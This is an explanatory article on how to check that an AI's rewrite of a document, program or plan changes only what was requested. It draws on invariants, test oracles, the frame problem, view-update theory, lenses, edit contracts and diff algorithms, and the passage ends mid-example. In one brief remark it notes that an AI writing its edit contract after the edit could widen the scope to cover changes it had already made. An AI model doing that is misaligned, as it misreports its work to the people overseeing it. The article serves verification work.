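# Checking that an AI rewrite keeps what the user asked it to preserve

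## What it means for a rewrite to leave something unchanged

People routinely ask an AI system to change one thing in an existing document, program or plan and preserve everything else, usually with a phrase like "keep the rest as it is". The AI then produces a new version, called the rewrite. Checking that the rest was preserved is a problem older than AI. Programmers face it when they tidy working code, archivists when they convert files to a newer format, and legislative drafters when they amend a statute. Anyone checking that something is unchanged first needs a definition of "unchanged".

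Suppose a landlord asks an AI to raise the monthly rent in a lease from 1,200 to 1,350, with "everything else the same". The deposit clause reads "two months' rent, 2,400". If the AI follows the instruction literally and changes only the rent, the lease will contradict itself, because two months' rent is now 2,700. But correcting the deposit would change something the landlord told it to leave alone.

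The solution is to divide the text. The new rent is the *requested change*. The new deposit, 2,700, is a *required consequence* because the lease would be inconsistent without it, even though the landlord did not mention it. Everything else is a *protected part*, including the names, the start date, the pet rule and the words "two months' rent" in the deposit clause. Any alteration to a protected part is a *collateral change*.

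Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, make much the same distinctions for office files, and Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, makes them for the sentences of a scientific manuscript. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, an analyst wants California's electricity total for January corrected from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The AI has to correct the workbook, the chart in a slide deck and the conclusions that depend on the figure, and leave other states, other months and the raw records unchanged. Wu and Wu also caution that permission to change something does not make the change mandatory, so being allowed to edit the deposit clause does not give an AI a reason to reword it.

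Required consequences can be hard to find. Lawyers call them consequential amendments, and *Instructor Guidance Note—Consequential amendments* (2025), from the Australian government's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), lists where to look for them. A drafter amending section 31 must look for "section 31", but also for "sections 29 to 35", which includes the section without naming it. OPC calls searching essential but not sufficient, because the drafter will find some consequences only by thinking through the effects of the change. In the lease, for example, a search for "1,200" will never find "2,400".

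It is also not always clear that one change requires another. According to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Security Deposits*, an owner who raises the rent *can* collect more money to raise the deposit to match (though a two-month deposit would be illegal in New York). Consumer Ed's *Landlord increasing security deposit in conjunction with rental increase* (2022), an advice column from the state of Georgia, says the answer depends on the lease. So a landlord might well be content with the 2,400 already held, in which case the words "two months' rent" have to be removed instead. Comparing the two texts can't settle this because it depends on what the landlord wants, so a checker needs to know that before it starts.

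### Three forms of invariant

An *invariant* is a property of the original, *x*, that must still hold in the rewrite, *y*, or a value that must be the same in both.

The strictest form is identical text in a region, which means that some part of *y* has exactly the same characters as the same part of *x*. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that checks an AI's edits to documents before saving them. In one task, the AI must change a paper's title while keeping the line with the author's name and two section labels exactly as they were. This check requires no understanding of the document, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as writing "1 June" as "June 1".

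A more flexible form is an equal observation, which requires only that some chosen feature *q* be the same in both versions, so that q(x) = q(y). For the lease, *q* might be the day rent is due or the set of people who sign. Anything *q* does not capture may change. Identical text is the special case in which *q* returns the characters themselves. Wu and Wu write the requirement as q(new) ≡ q(original), where ≡ stands for whatever comparison the task implements. They say explicitly that ≡ means neither byte-for-byte identity nor sameness of meaning in general.

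The remaining form is a condition that is true both before and after the rewrite, even if the values in it change. For example, "The deposit equals twice the monthly rent" is true of the old lease, where 2,400 = 2 × 1,200, and of the corrected one, where 2,700 = 2 × 1,350. Computer scientists have long distinguished such conditions from requirements that a value stay the same. Liskov and Wing's 1994 paper *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* illustrates the difference with a "bag", a container with a limit on how many items it may hold. Whether the number of items is within the limit can be checked in each state of the bag separately, but checking that the limit never changes requires comparing pairs of states.

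Now ask whether the deposit in the lease has changed. The answer depends entirely on the comparison:

| What one compares | Rent 1,350, deposit 2,400 | Rent 1,350, deposit 2,700 | Original returned untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the deposit clause | Same | Different | Same |
| Deposit as a sum of money | Same | Different | Same |
| "Deposit equals twice the rent" | Broken | Holds | Holds |

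The lease that contradicts itself passes two of these checks, while the lease the landlord presumably wants passes only one. None of the checks is faulty, but each tests something different, and "everything else the same" doesn't specify which to use. A landlord who wants a coherent lease has to keep the condition and drop the text and money comparisons for this one clause. Keeping a condition can require further changes when the requested change alone would break it, and these are the required consequences. But different amounts can satisfy the same condition. A rent of 1,400 with a deposit of 2,800 would also pass, so a separate check has to verify the rent.

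Archivists reached a similar view. *InSPECT Framework Report* (Knight, 2009) describes how curators who convert digital files list the "significant properties" that must survive, because keeping every property may be impractical. Knight's project decided that no single list could be definitive, since what is significant depends on who will use the file and for what. A curator preparing e-mails for mobile phones may drop their formatting. A bank checking a tenant's outgoings needs the rent figure from the lease, while a court may need the exact wording.

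Comparing a spreadsheet's displayed values can give a different result from comparing its formulas. In another of Wu and Wu's tasks, an AI agent produced a workbook with the right numbers, but its operator reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. A comparison of displayed values would not reveal the replacement, even though the cell will no longer update when the source data change.

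### The original as judge

Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the shortage of oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing, because a machine can generate thousands of inputs but somebody still has to know the correct answers. Preservation is easier to check than correctness in this one respect, because the original text is already available for comparison. Someone reviewing a rewritten lease needs a lawyer to judge whether a new clause is enforceable, but only needs the old lease to check whether the rule about pets was kept.

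Regression testing, which checks that a change to a program has not broken what used to work, also uses the old version as an oracle. Barr and colleagues extend this to cases where the requirements change. If Dᵢ is the oracle for the old version and ΔD covers the cases with new requirements, the oracle for the new version is ΔD on those cases and Dᵢ on all others. In the lease, ΔD covers the rent and the deposit, and the old text is the oracle for everything else. The original can therefore serve as an oracle only after someone has decided what should change.

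Using the original as the standard for checking a rewrite also carries over the original's mistakes. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that tests that record a program's current behavior can detect later drift but cannot reveal faults that were already there when the recording began. Similarly, if the old lease misspells the tenant's name, a rewrite that keeps the misspelling passes and one that corrects it without comment fails. That is arguably the right result for a check of preservation, but it doesn't show whether the lease is any good.

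Preservation is also harder to verify than correctness because there is no complete list of what to check, a difficulty that matters more in practice. The requested change affects one number, so preservation covers everything else in the document. Barr and colleagues count anything a tester can discern and find meaningful as an observation, even the heat a machine gives off while it runs the program. For a lease, that would include clause numbering, margins, hidden comments and the author's name in the file's properties. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) makes the same point about programs. It describes the previous version's output as a partial oracle and deciding which aspects of the program's behavior matter as an open problem.

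Wu and Wu report that on fifty easy editing tasks, the agent Codex passed every check on the content it was supposed to change but still failed eight of the tasks. All eight were spreadsheets in which a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. A checker that compared only cell contents would have passed them.

### False alarms, misses and the no-op

A *false alarm* occurs when a check rejects an acceptable rewrite, and a *miss* occurs when it accepts a rewrite with a collateral change. A character-by-character comparison of the lease raises a false alarm over "June 1". Comparing only the numbers in the lease avoids that false alarm but misses the deletion of "not" from "the tenant may not sublet".

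Barr and colleagues define this precisely. Let G be a judge that is always right, which nobody has except in trivial cases, and let D be the actual check. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is acceptable and there are no misses. D is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything acceptable and there are no false alarms. In general, a check cannot be both. For a given observation, a stricter comparison tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms.

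A check can raise a false alarm over a trivial difference. One of Wu and Wu's checks rejected a chart that contained the exact approved value, because the reference answer was rounded and differed by 23 megawatt-hours in twenty million. Another rejected speaker notes that explicitly excluded four cancelled flights, because the notes lacked the exact Chinese phrase for "already excluded". Both checks concerned content the AI had to supply, but a preservation check with a badly chosen comparison fails in the same way.

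Many real differences are intended, and these cause false alarms that are harder to eliminate. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old version of a program and failed on a proposed new one, so each test had found a real difference in behavior. After automated filters had removed many of the unpromising tests, the researchers took 41 cases to the engineers responsible and asked whether the change was deliberate. Eight, about one in five, were confirmed faults. Four of those would have caused serious failures, and dismissing an intended change took an engineer only a few minutes, so the exercise was clearly worthwhile. But the researchers could not tell from the old program which differences were intended.

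Missed changes are harder to notice, and they can accumulate. Chen and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues in which documents lose fidelity over long editing workflows.

A *no-op* is an output that returns the original unchanged, and it passes every preservation check on the text, however many are added. If *y* is *x*, then q(y) = q(x) for any *q* that gives the same answer every time, and any condition true of the old text is true of the new. When Wu and Wu ran their own checker on the untouched files from their fifty hardest tasks, the files scored 100 out of 100 for preservation and 0 for the task. A refusal also leaves the text unchanged. Chen and colleagues observe that an AI can stay within its authority by declining to edit and still fail the person who asked. A preservation score therefore means little without a separate check that the AI made the requested change and any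 other changes it requires.

### Documents, code and plans

How much a checker can verify depends on what it can observe. All of a document's text is visible, so a machine can compare every character. But the parties to a lease care about its meaning, and someone has to read the lease to check whether that has changed.

A rewrite of code usually has to preserve what the code does rather than its text. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines refactoring as restructuring software without changing its "observable behavior", which is observed by running the program. Two versions can behave the same on every input anyone has tried and differ on the next. The definition also doesn't specify who is observing. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring?* (2022) distinguishes one specific observer, all possible observers together, and reasonable observers, and argues that Fowler very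 probably means the reasonable ones. If behavior had to stay the same for all possible observers, refactoring would be impossible, because almost any change alters something measurable, even if only the running time.

A rewritten plan usually has to keep the commitments that other people rely on, and it has to remain feasible. How similar its steps are to the old ones is a poor measure of either. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) compared ways of revising a plan, and the method that stayed closest to the old plan generally broke the most commitments between agents. Even the closest plan had to differ somewhere, and the steps it dropped could be the ones others were counting on. Some of the steps it kept no longer served their purpose because the world had changed. Because this can happen, plans are an exception to the rule about no-ops.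 If the ferry has stopped running on Sundays, a plan to take the Sunday ferry fails the condition that every step is feasible, even if the rewrite doesn't change a word.

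## Writing down what may change and what may not

A person who wants most of a document preserved can list the protected parts, or list what may change and protect everything else. Either works for a one-page lease. But a list of protected parts gets longer as the document does, while a list of permitted changes grows only with the edit. It is also hard to think of everything that needs protecting. Few analysts would think to write "keep the hidden worksheet hidden", but a hidden worksheet became visible in eight of Wu and Wu's spreadsheet tasks.

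### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into this difficulty long before language models. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by reasoning in a formal language about what its actions would achieve. Such a program needs a rule for the effects of each action. Suppose a robot moves a red block from a table to a shelf. The rule for moving gives the block's new location but not its color, so the program cannot conclude that the block is still red. Someone could add rules that moving a block doesn't change its color or weight, and that painting a block doesn't change its location. With 20 actions and 100 properties there are 2,000 pairs, and nearly all would need a rule that the action leaves the property unchanged. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the *frame problem*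 as the problem of avoiding all those statements about what doesn't change.

In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed assuming by default that a fact continues to hold unless there is a reason to conclude otherwise. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the proposal remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. Applying the default still requires knowing a change's indirect effects, which researchers call ramifications. For example, moving the block also moves a lamp standing on it. Similarly, the deposit in the lease depends on the rent, and an AI that applied the default without noticing the link would leave the deposit at 2,400.

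*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem for procedures, the named pieces of code that make up a program. If a specification gives only the result a procedure must achieve, the procedure can meet it and still change anything else. The paper's remedy, adapted from AI, is to write down, for each thing that can change, which operations could have changed it. For the lease, one such line would be "the deposit changes only if the rent or the number of months changes". Writing that line also draws the writer's attention to the link between rent and deposit.

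Program verifiers now have a notation for this. The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against written specifications, uses a program with two counters:

```java
//@ assignable counter1;
//@ ensures counter1 == 1 + \old(counter1);
public void increment1() { counter1 += 1; }
```

The `ensures` line gives the required result, with `\old` marking the value before the call. The `assignable` line lists everything the procedure may write to. Both counters start at zero, the program calls `increment1`, and the tool then tries to prove that `counter2` is still zero. Without the `assignable` line, the proof fails even though the code never writes to `counter2`, because the tool reasons about the call from the specification alone. Adding "`counter2` is unchanged" would fix this example, but nobody can do that for every variable in a large program, especially since some are not visible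 inside the procedure. An `assignable` line naming only `counter1` covers them all. *Specifications*, a chapter of the manual for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, makes the same comparison with a class of six fields, where the programmer can either declare five unchanged or write `modifies` and name the sixth.

The differences between the two tools also matter for ordinary instructions. By default, a procedure with no such clause may change everything in OpenJML and nothing in Dafny. A landlord who writes only "raise the rent" has left out the clause, so the AI has to guess which default applies. If there are two such clauses, OpenJML permits changes only to what both name, while Dafny permits changes to anything either names. Under OpenJML's rule, "you may edit the rent clause" followed by "you may edit the deposit clause" would permit no edits. The landlord presumably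 means Dafny's rule, which would permit edits to both.

Both tools also forbid writing to a protected location even when the new value equals the old one, whereas some other verifiers compare only the values before and after. This difference matters when writing leaves traces, such as a tracked change or a new modification date. It doesn't matter for the text alone, since a lease clause retyped with the same characters is unchanged.

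A procedure that does nothing satisfies any `assignable` clause, so only the `ensures` line rules out a no-op.

### Editing one part of a larger whole

Database researchers developed a more exact theory of edits that leave everything else unchanged. A *view* is the portion of a database that a particular user sees, such as a table of products and their costs. When the user edits the view, the system must translate the edit into a change to the whole database, and usually many changes would produce the view the user wants. *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) started from the intuition that an edit to the view shouldn't alter information outside it. *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022) describes any change outside the view as an unintended side effect.

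To make this precise, let *s* be the whole database and f(s) the view. A *complement*, g(s), is any other view that contains enough to reconstruct *s* when combined with f(s). If *u* is the user's edit to the view and *T* the resulting change to the database, then *T* must satisfy

f(T(s)) = u(f(s)) and g(T(s)) = g(s).

The view changes as requested and the complement stays constant. Because the view and its complement together determine the database, at most one new database meets both conditions. Sometimes none does, and then the system cannot carry out the edit under that complement.

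The difficulty is in choosing the complement. One of Bancilhon and Spyratos's examples is a database of costs, sale prices, profits and profit rates, in which profit is price minus cost and the rate is profit divided by cost. Take a product that costs 100 and sells for 150, and reduce its cost by 10 percent:

| Held constant | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 66.7% |
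| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 55.6% |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

All three rows are correct responses to "cut the cost and leave the rest alone". Bancilhon and Spyratos proved that unless a view shows everything or nothing, it has more than one minimal complement, so "the rest" has no unique meaning. They also proved that if a scheme for translating edits handles successive edits consistently and lets users undo each one, it holds some complement constant. An editor that follows such a scheme is therefore protecting something specific, even if nobody wrote down what it is.

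In the lease, the view is the rent, and the landlord can hold constant either the deposit or the number of months' rent it equals. By asking for "everything else the same", the landlord asks to keep both. But if the deposit stays at 2,400 and must equal two months' rent, the rent has to stay at 1,200, so the AI cannot raise it and satisfy the request as worded.

Another theorem shows that if one complement contains less information than a second, it permits every edit the second permits, with the same results, and may permit others. Protecting redundant information can therefore only block edits.

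Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, put the theory in a form that is easier to test. Their *lens* is a pair of functions: get extracts a view *a* from a source *c*, and put places a possibly edited view back into the old source. The functions should obey two laws:

- GetPut: put(get(c), c) = c. Putting the view back unedited must return exactly the original.
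- PutGet: get(put(a, c)) = a. Whatever the user put in must be there when the user looks again.

Take a lease with a rent of 1,200, a rule allowing one cat, and revision number 3, where the view is the rent alone. Here are five ways of putting a rent back:

| Method | Put back 1,200 | Put in 1,350 | GetPut | PutGet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rent only | 1,200; one cat; 3 | 1,350; one cat; 3 | Holds | Holds |
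| Replace the rent, always delete the pet rule | 1,200; no rule; 3 | 1,350; no rule; 3 | Broken | Holds |
| Return the lease untouched | 1,200; one cat; 3 | 1,200; one cat; 3 | Holds | Broken |
| Replace the rent; if it differs, add 1 to the revision | 1,200; one cat; 3 | 1,350; one cat; 4 | Holds | Holds |
| Replace the rent; if it differs, delete the pet rule | 1,200; one cat; 3 | 1,350; no rule; 3 | Holds | Holds |

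The last row shows a serious gap. GetPut tests protection only when the user has changed nothing, so a method that damages the lease only during a real edit satisfies both laws. Foster and colleagues discuss an optional third law, PutPut, which requires that putting in one view and then another give the same result as putting in only the second. Raising the rent to 1,350 and lowering it again would have to restore the original lease. The method that deletes the pet rule fails because the rule doesn't come back. Lenses that obey all three laws correspond, apart from some technical conditions, to Bancilhon and Spyratos's translations with a constant complement.

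The method that increases the revision number also fails PutPut because the number ends at 5, yet a revision number is supposed to go up. Foster and colleagues left the law optional because several of their useful lenses break it.

These laws are about functions, but an AI may give a different rewrite each time it receives the same request, so passing them once would prove little about the next edit. A checker can still apply the two equations for a single edit to any rewrite, once somebody has chosen the complement.

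### From a loose request to an edit contract

An *edit contract* is a machine-checkable statement of what an edit may change and what it must preserve. Chen and colleagues' REVGUARD enforces such contracts. You can write one from an ordinary request as follows.

1. Write each target as a place, an old value and a new value. If the old value isn't there, the request was about some other version of the document and the edit should stop.
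2. Set the allowed scope as narrowly as the task permits: a figure rather than a clause, a clause rather than a page.
3. List the permitted consequences. Search for the old value, then read for anything calculated from it, and mark each consequence as required or merely allowed.
4. Copy out the exact strings that must survive, especially short words like "not" that reverse a meaning. In a plan, this step would cover the commitments other people rely on.
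5. For the remaining text, require equality up to a named *normalization*, meaning a stated set of differences to remove before comparing. "Ignore repeated spaces" is specific enough for a machine and "ignore trivial differences" is not. Even a specific one can be unsafe: with punctuation removed, 1,350 and 13.50 are the same.
6. Set a size limit, such as a maximum number of words added or removed.
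7. Decide what happens when the requirements conflict.

The size limit matters most when the scope has to be wide, as in "shorten the introduction". Foster and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which Keller set out for databases in 1985. Under this standard, an update is unacceptable if some part of its changes would have achieved the same thing. That is closer to what people mean by an unnecessary change, but counting words is much easier.

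Here is a short version of the lease:

```text
1. Landlord: R. Osei. Tenant: M. Lind.
2. Term: twelve months from 1 June.
3. Rent: 1,200 a month, due on the first.
4. Deposit: two months' rent, 2,400.
5. Late payment: 5% of the monthly rent.
6. The tenant may keep one cat.
7. The tenant may not sublet.
```

The figure to change is in clause 3. A search for "1,200" finds nothing else, but reading for anything calculated from the rent also finds clauses 4 and 5. Clause 5 needs no edit because it refers to the rent by name and contains no figure, so the fee rises from 60 to 67.50 under the same wording. A landlord who wanted the fee to stay at 60 would have to ask for that separately. Clause 4 contains both a rule and a figure, which no longer match after the increase.

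So the AI has to ask. A good question would set out the choice: at the new rent, two months' rent is 2,700, so should the deposit rise to 2,700, or stay at 2,400 without the words "two months' rent"? Each answer completes a different edit contract:

| Part of the edit contract | Deposit rises | Deposit stays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Clause 3: 1,200 becomes 1,350 | Clause 3: 1,200 becomes 1,350 |
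| Allowed scope | The figures in clauses 3 and 4 | The figure in clause 3; the words "two months' rent," in clause 4 |
| Consequence, now required | Clause 4: 2,400 becomes 2,700 | Clause 4: delete "two months' rent," |
| Exact strings to keep | "two months' rent"; "may not sublet"; both names | "2,400"; "may not sublet"; both names |
| Everything else | Equal after collapsing repeated spaces and line breaks | Equal after collapsing repeated spaces and line breaks |
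| Size limit | Two figures replaced; no words added or removed | One figure replaced; three words removed |
| On conflict | Return the original and ask | Return the original and ask |

Suppose the landlord chooses the higher deposit. The self-contradicting lease now fails because clause 4 still has 2,400, and the untouched original fails because clause 3 still has 1,200. A lease with the right figures but "June 1" in clause 2 also fails, because the normalization covers only spaces and line breaks. If the landlord doesn't care how dates look, the normalization should cover date format too.

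An AI that asked about every detail would be useless, so a reasonable rule is to ask only when two readings of the request lead to different documents and neither the request nor the document settles which is right. The deposit meets that test. The AI may also be able to ask in advance. According to Foster and colleagues, Keller proposed in 1986 that a database system should ask users about such ambiguities when they define a view. A landlord with thirty leases could decide once that deposits change with rents, and the AI would not need to ask again at each later increase.

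Someone should write the edit contract, which states what may change and what may not, before the edit begins. An AI that writes it afterwards can widen the scope to allow changes it has already made.

### Invariants nobody wrote down

The steps above work only if someone notices that the deposit depends on the rent. Programmers have the same trouble with code. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) points out that explicit invariants would show programmers what to preserve when modifying code, but programmers usually leave them implicit. The paper's tool, Daikon, infers them by running the program on a set of tests, recording the values of variables at chosen points, and reporting properties that held throughout. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007)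 lists the kinds of property Daikon can report, including constants (x = a), ranges (a ≤ x ≤ b) and linear relationships (y = ax + b).

"The deposit is twice the rent" is a linear relationship, deposit = a × rent + b, with a = 2 and b = 0. One lease with a rent of 1,200 and a deposit of 2,400 is not enough to find it, because infinitely many lines fit that lease, including "the deposit is the rent plus 1,200". If another of the landlord's leases has a rent of 900 and a deposit of 1,800, only one line fits both, and a third lease would test it.

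Ernst and colleagues found that Daikon rediscovered the known invariants of textbook programs. On a C program with no known invariants, it found some that helped with a modification. However, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in an earlier paper of the same title, warn that accuracy depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases. If every lease in a landlord's files happens to start on the first of a month, a tool like Daikon could report that as an invariant, and a checker that adopted it would reject a valid lease starting on the 15th. Somebody has to review the list of candidate invariants, though this is easier than thinking of them all.

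Sometimes people have written the rules down, but not in a form a machine can check. Many software projects now keep an instruction file for AI agents, often called AGENTS.md, with lines such as "Use pnpm, not npm" (both are programs for installing packages). *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns these files into executable checks. The system first splits each file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't apply to the whole project. A language model then rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense by itself, and sorts it by how a program could enforce it.

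ContextCov generates checks that intercept forbidden commands before they run. It also generates searches over the parsed code to check coding style, and tests on a dependency graph to check which parts of a program depend on which. It gives rules that need judgment, such as a ban on using another component's storage, to a language model, whose verdicts produce only warnings. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them.

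Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from twelve open-source projects. The tasks predate agent instruction files, so a language model wrote one for each project from its existing documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks from these files, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in existing code. Human reviewers examined a random sample of 384 flags and judged 82.81 percent to be correct, so about one in six was a false alarm. The study doesn't measure how many real violations the checks missed.

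Correct flags can also mislead anyone checking preservation. If the existing code already breaks a rule, the rule is not an invariant of the original, and a checker that applies it to the whole rewrite will report old violations as if the AI had introduced them. ContextCov can run these checks on only the changed code.

The same agent then attempted the tasks under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
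|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and a language model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instruction file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The violation figures favor ContextCov because its own checks determined what counted as a violation, and only the agent in the last row received feedback from those checks while working. The critic's 50.3 percent needs extra caution because Sharma reports the identical count, 151 of 300, for a different measurement of the same code.

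The share of tasks solved is better evidence, since it comes from the benchmark's own tests. ContextCov's agent solved 172 tasks, and the agent with only the file solved 159 (p = 0.031). However, Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and after a standard correction the difference would not be statistically significant. The result is still some evidence against the worry that enforcing rules makes an agent much worse at its main task.

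### Edit contracts that are too loose or too tight

"Use pnpm" could mean "don't use npm here" or "use no other package manager anywhere". Sharma's system takes the strict reading and blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the project. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false alarm, while unnoticed violations accumulate. Sharma also treats ambiguity as a defect in the instructions and expects blocking to push developers to fix it. Expecting unambiguous instructions is fair for a file that governs thousands of edits, but it is a lot to expect of a landlord who wants to change one number.

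General and specific instructions can also conflict. Dafny has a sensible rule for the equivalent case in code. A specialized version of a procedure that replaces a general one may modify only what the general one was allowed to modify. By the same rule, if a letting agency permits its AI to edit only figures in leases, an individual request could narrow that permission but not extend it. Keeping the deposit at 2,400 would then need the agency's approval, because it involves deleting words.

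For a lease, an edit contract that is too tight is better than one that is too loose, because it fails visibly, with a rejected edit or an unnecessary question. If the contract allowed edits anywhere in clause 4 and set no size limit, the AI could write "two months' rent, 2,700, non-refundable" and pass every remaining check, and the tenant wouldn't find out until the end of the lease.

The balance is different when the alarm goes to an AI agent instead of a person, because the agent may rework correct code to satisfy a mistaken check. In Sharma's experiment, ContextCov's agent used all five allowed rounds of feedback on 29 of the 300 tasks. On pylint, the project with the most checks (135), it solved none of the six tasks, while the agent with only the instruction file solved three. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks were the cause, and on django, which had 73 checks and 114 tasks,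 ContextCov's agent solved nine more tasks than the agent without checks.

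## Comparing the original with the rewrite by line, by structure and by meaning

If the landlord chooses the higher deposit, the edit contract for the lease allows only two figures, repeated spaces and line breaks to change. The method a checker uses to find differences determines which ones it reports.

### Hashes and exact match

The strictest check uses a *hash*, a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, two different texts will in practice never share one. So a checker can record the hash of each protected clause before the edit, compute it again afterwards and reject the rewrite if any hash has changed. The checker doesn't need to keep a copy of the lease, which helps if it is confidential.

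Clauses 3 and 4 each contain a figure that must change, so their hashes will change too. The checker can instead blank those two figures in both versions and hash what remains. The blanked lease is a complement in Bancilhon and Spyratos's sense, and equal hashes mean that it stayed constant. The checker must blank only those two figures, because if it blanks every number, it will miss a change in the late fee from 5% to 50%.

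A hash comparison detects any change in the region it covers, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. If an AI replaces the curly apostrophe in "two months’ rent" with a straight one, clause 4 fails the check just as it would if the AI had rewritten the whole clause.

### Comparing line by line

To find where two versions differ, programmers usually run a *line diff*. It looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order. Every other line of the original counts as deleted, and every other line of the rewrite as inserted. Suppose an AI raises the rent and also swaps two rules:

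```diff
- Rent: 1,200
- One cat
+ Rent: 1,350
  No subletting
+ One cat
```

Both versions contain both rules, but in opposite orders, so the common subsequence can contain only one of them. The diff shows two deletions and two insertions.

*An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) treats finding the shortest list of edits as finding a route across a grid. The lines of the original run along the top and the lines of the rewrite run down the side. A step to the right deletes a line and a step down inserts one. Where two lines match, a diagonal step keeps the line and doesn't count as an edit. The route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the fewest deletions and insertions gives the shortest list.

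The time this takes grows with N × D, where N is the combined length of the two versions and D is the number of insertions and deletions. For two versions of a 10,000-line file that differ by four such edits, N × D is 80,000, while the full grid has 100 million squares.

A cruder checker would compare line 12 with line 12, which goes wrong as soon as somebody inserts a line above. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked how long lines added by people and AI agents to 215 open-source projects lasted before someone changed them. It tested three tracking methods against 299 lines that one author had labeled by hand. When the method that relied on line numbers reported a change, it was right an estimated 35.9 percent of the time. A method that followed each line through insertions and moves was right 98.7 percent of the time.

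Even a well-aligned line diff detects only additions and deletions, and lines don't correspond to the units a program consists of, according to *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, 2014). A line diff also needs files that have already been paired, as *Program Element Matching for Multi-Version Program Analyses* (Kim and Notkin, 2006) notes. If an AI renames a file, a checker that pairs files by name will report the whole file as deleted.

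A line diff reports every change to the text unless it is set to ignore some. Its main fault is that it reports too much, and a reviewer reading a long list of harmless differences can easily overlook a harmful one.

### Comparing trees

Programs and settings files have a structure that a parser can recover as a tree. In a program's *syntax tree*, a method contains statements, which contain expressions, which contain names and values. Falleri and colleagues' tool, GumTree, compares two such trees. Here is their worked example with the names changed. The original is a Java method that returns a message about the rent:

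```java
public String notice(int days) {
    if (days == 0) return "Late";
}
```

The rewrite distinguishes rent that is due today from rent that is a day late:

```java
private String notice(int days) {
    if (days == 0) return "Due";
    else if (days == -1) return "Late";
}
```

GumTree compares them in four steps.

1. Parse both versions into trees. Each node has a type, such as "return statement", and sometimes a value, such as `"Late"`.
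2. Work down from the top and match the largest identical subtrees. Here they include `days == 0` and `return "Late"`. A minimum height prevents single names like `days` from matching everywhere.
3. Work up from the bottom and match the containers. Two nodes of the same type match if enough of the nodes beneath them already match. The score is twice the number of matched nodes divided by the number of nodes beneath both containers. The old `if` has five nodes beneath it, all matched, and the new outer `if` has twelve, so the score is 2 × 5 / (5 + 12) = 0.59. Falleri and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.5. GumTree then searches inside matched containers for leftover pairs, such as `public` and `private`.
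4. Derive the operations that turn the old tree into the new one. The possible operations are insert, delete, update and move.

GumTree lists seven insertions, one move and one update. The insertions build the new branch and the new message, and the move puts `return "Late"` inside that branch. The update, listed separately, changes the method from `public` to `private`, which stops other parts of the program from calling it. If the user asked only for better messages, this is a collateral change.

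GumTree computes a hash for each subtree, so it can test whether two subtrees are identical without comparing them node by node.

Finding the shortest list of operations is impractical for large trees when the list can include moves, so GumTree uses rules of thumb. *Analyzing Iterative Improvements to Structural Code Diffs* evaluates later refinements, which must balance the quality of the list against speed. If GumTree matches parts of the trees poorly, it can report a moved statement as deleted and reinserted. But the operations always cover every difference between the two trees, so the comparison can miss only what the trees leave out, which usually includes spacing and often comments.

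Three of GumTree's developers compared it with a line diff on 144 small changes to Java files. In 137 cases, a majority thought GumTree's output helped them understand the change. A majority preferred GumTree in 66 cases, preferred the line diff in 12 and rated them equal in 61. These are good results, but the raters were judging their own tool.

The advantage is clearer when an AI rearranges a file. Suppose someone asks an AI to put the keys of this settings file in alphabetical order:

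```json
{
  "user": "app",
  "timeout": 30,
  "retries": 3,
  "port": 5432,
  "host": "db1"
}
```

The AI returns this:

```json
{
  "host": "db1",
  "port": 5432,
  "retries": 3,
  "timeout": 300,
  "user": "app"
}
```

The longest common subsequence is the two braces and one setting, either `port` or `retries`, so a line diff reports the other four settings as deleted and reinserted. A structural comparison that matches settings by name reports only that the timeout changed from 30 to 300. Matching by name is safe because the file is JSON, where the order of named settings has no meaning. GumTree uses ordered trees, so it would report several moves as well as the update. Researchers who score long series of AI edits also use parsers suited to each file type.

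The opposite can also happen, where a tiny change to the text has a large effect. This Python function adds up a landlord's rents:

```python
def total_rent(rents):
    total = 0
    for rent in rents:
        total += rent
    return total
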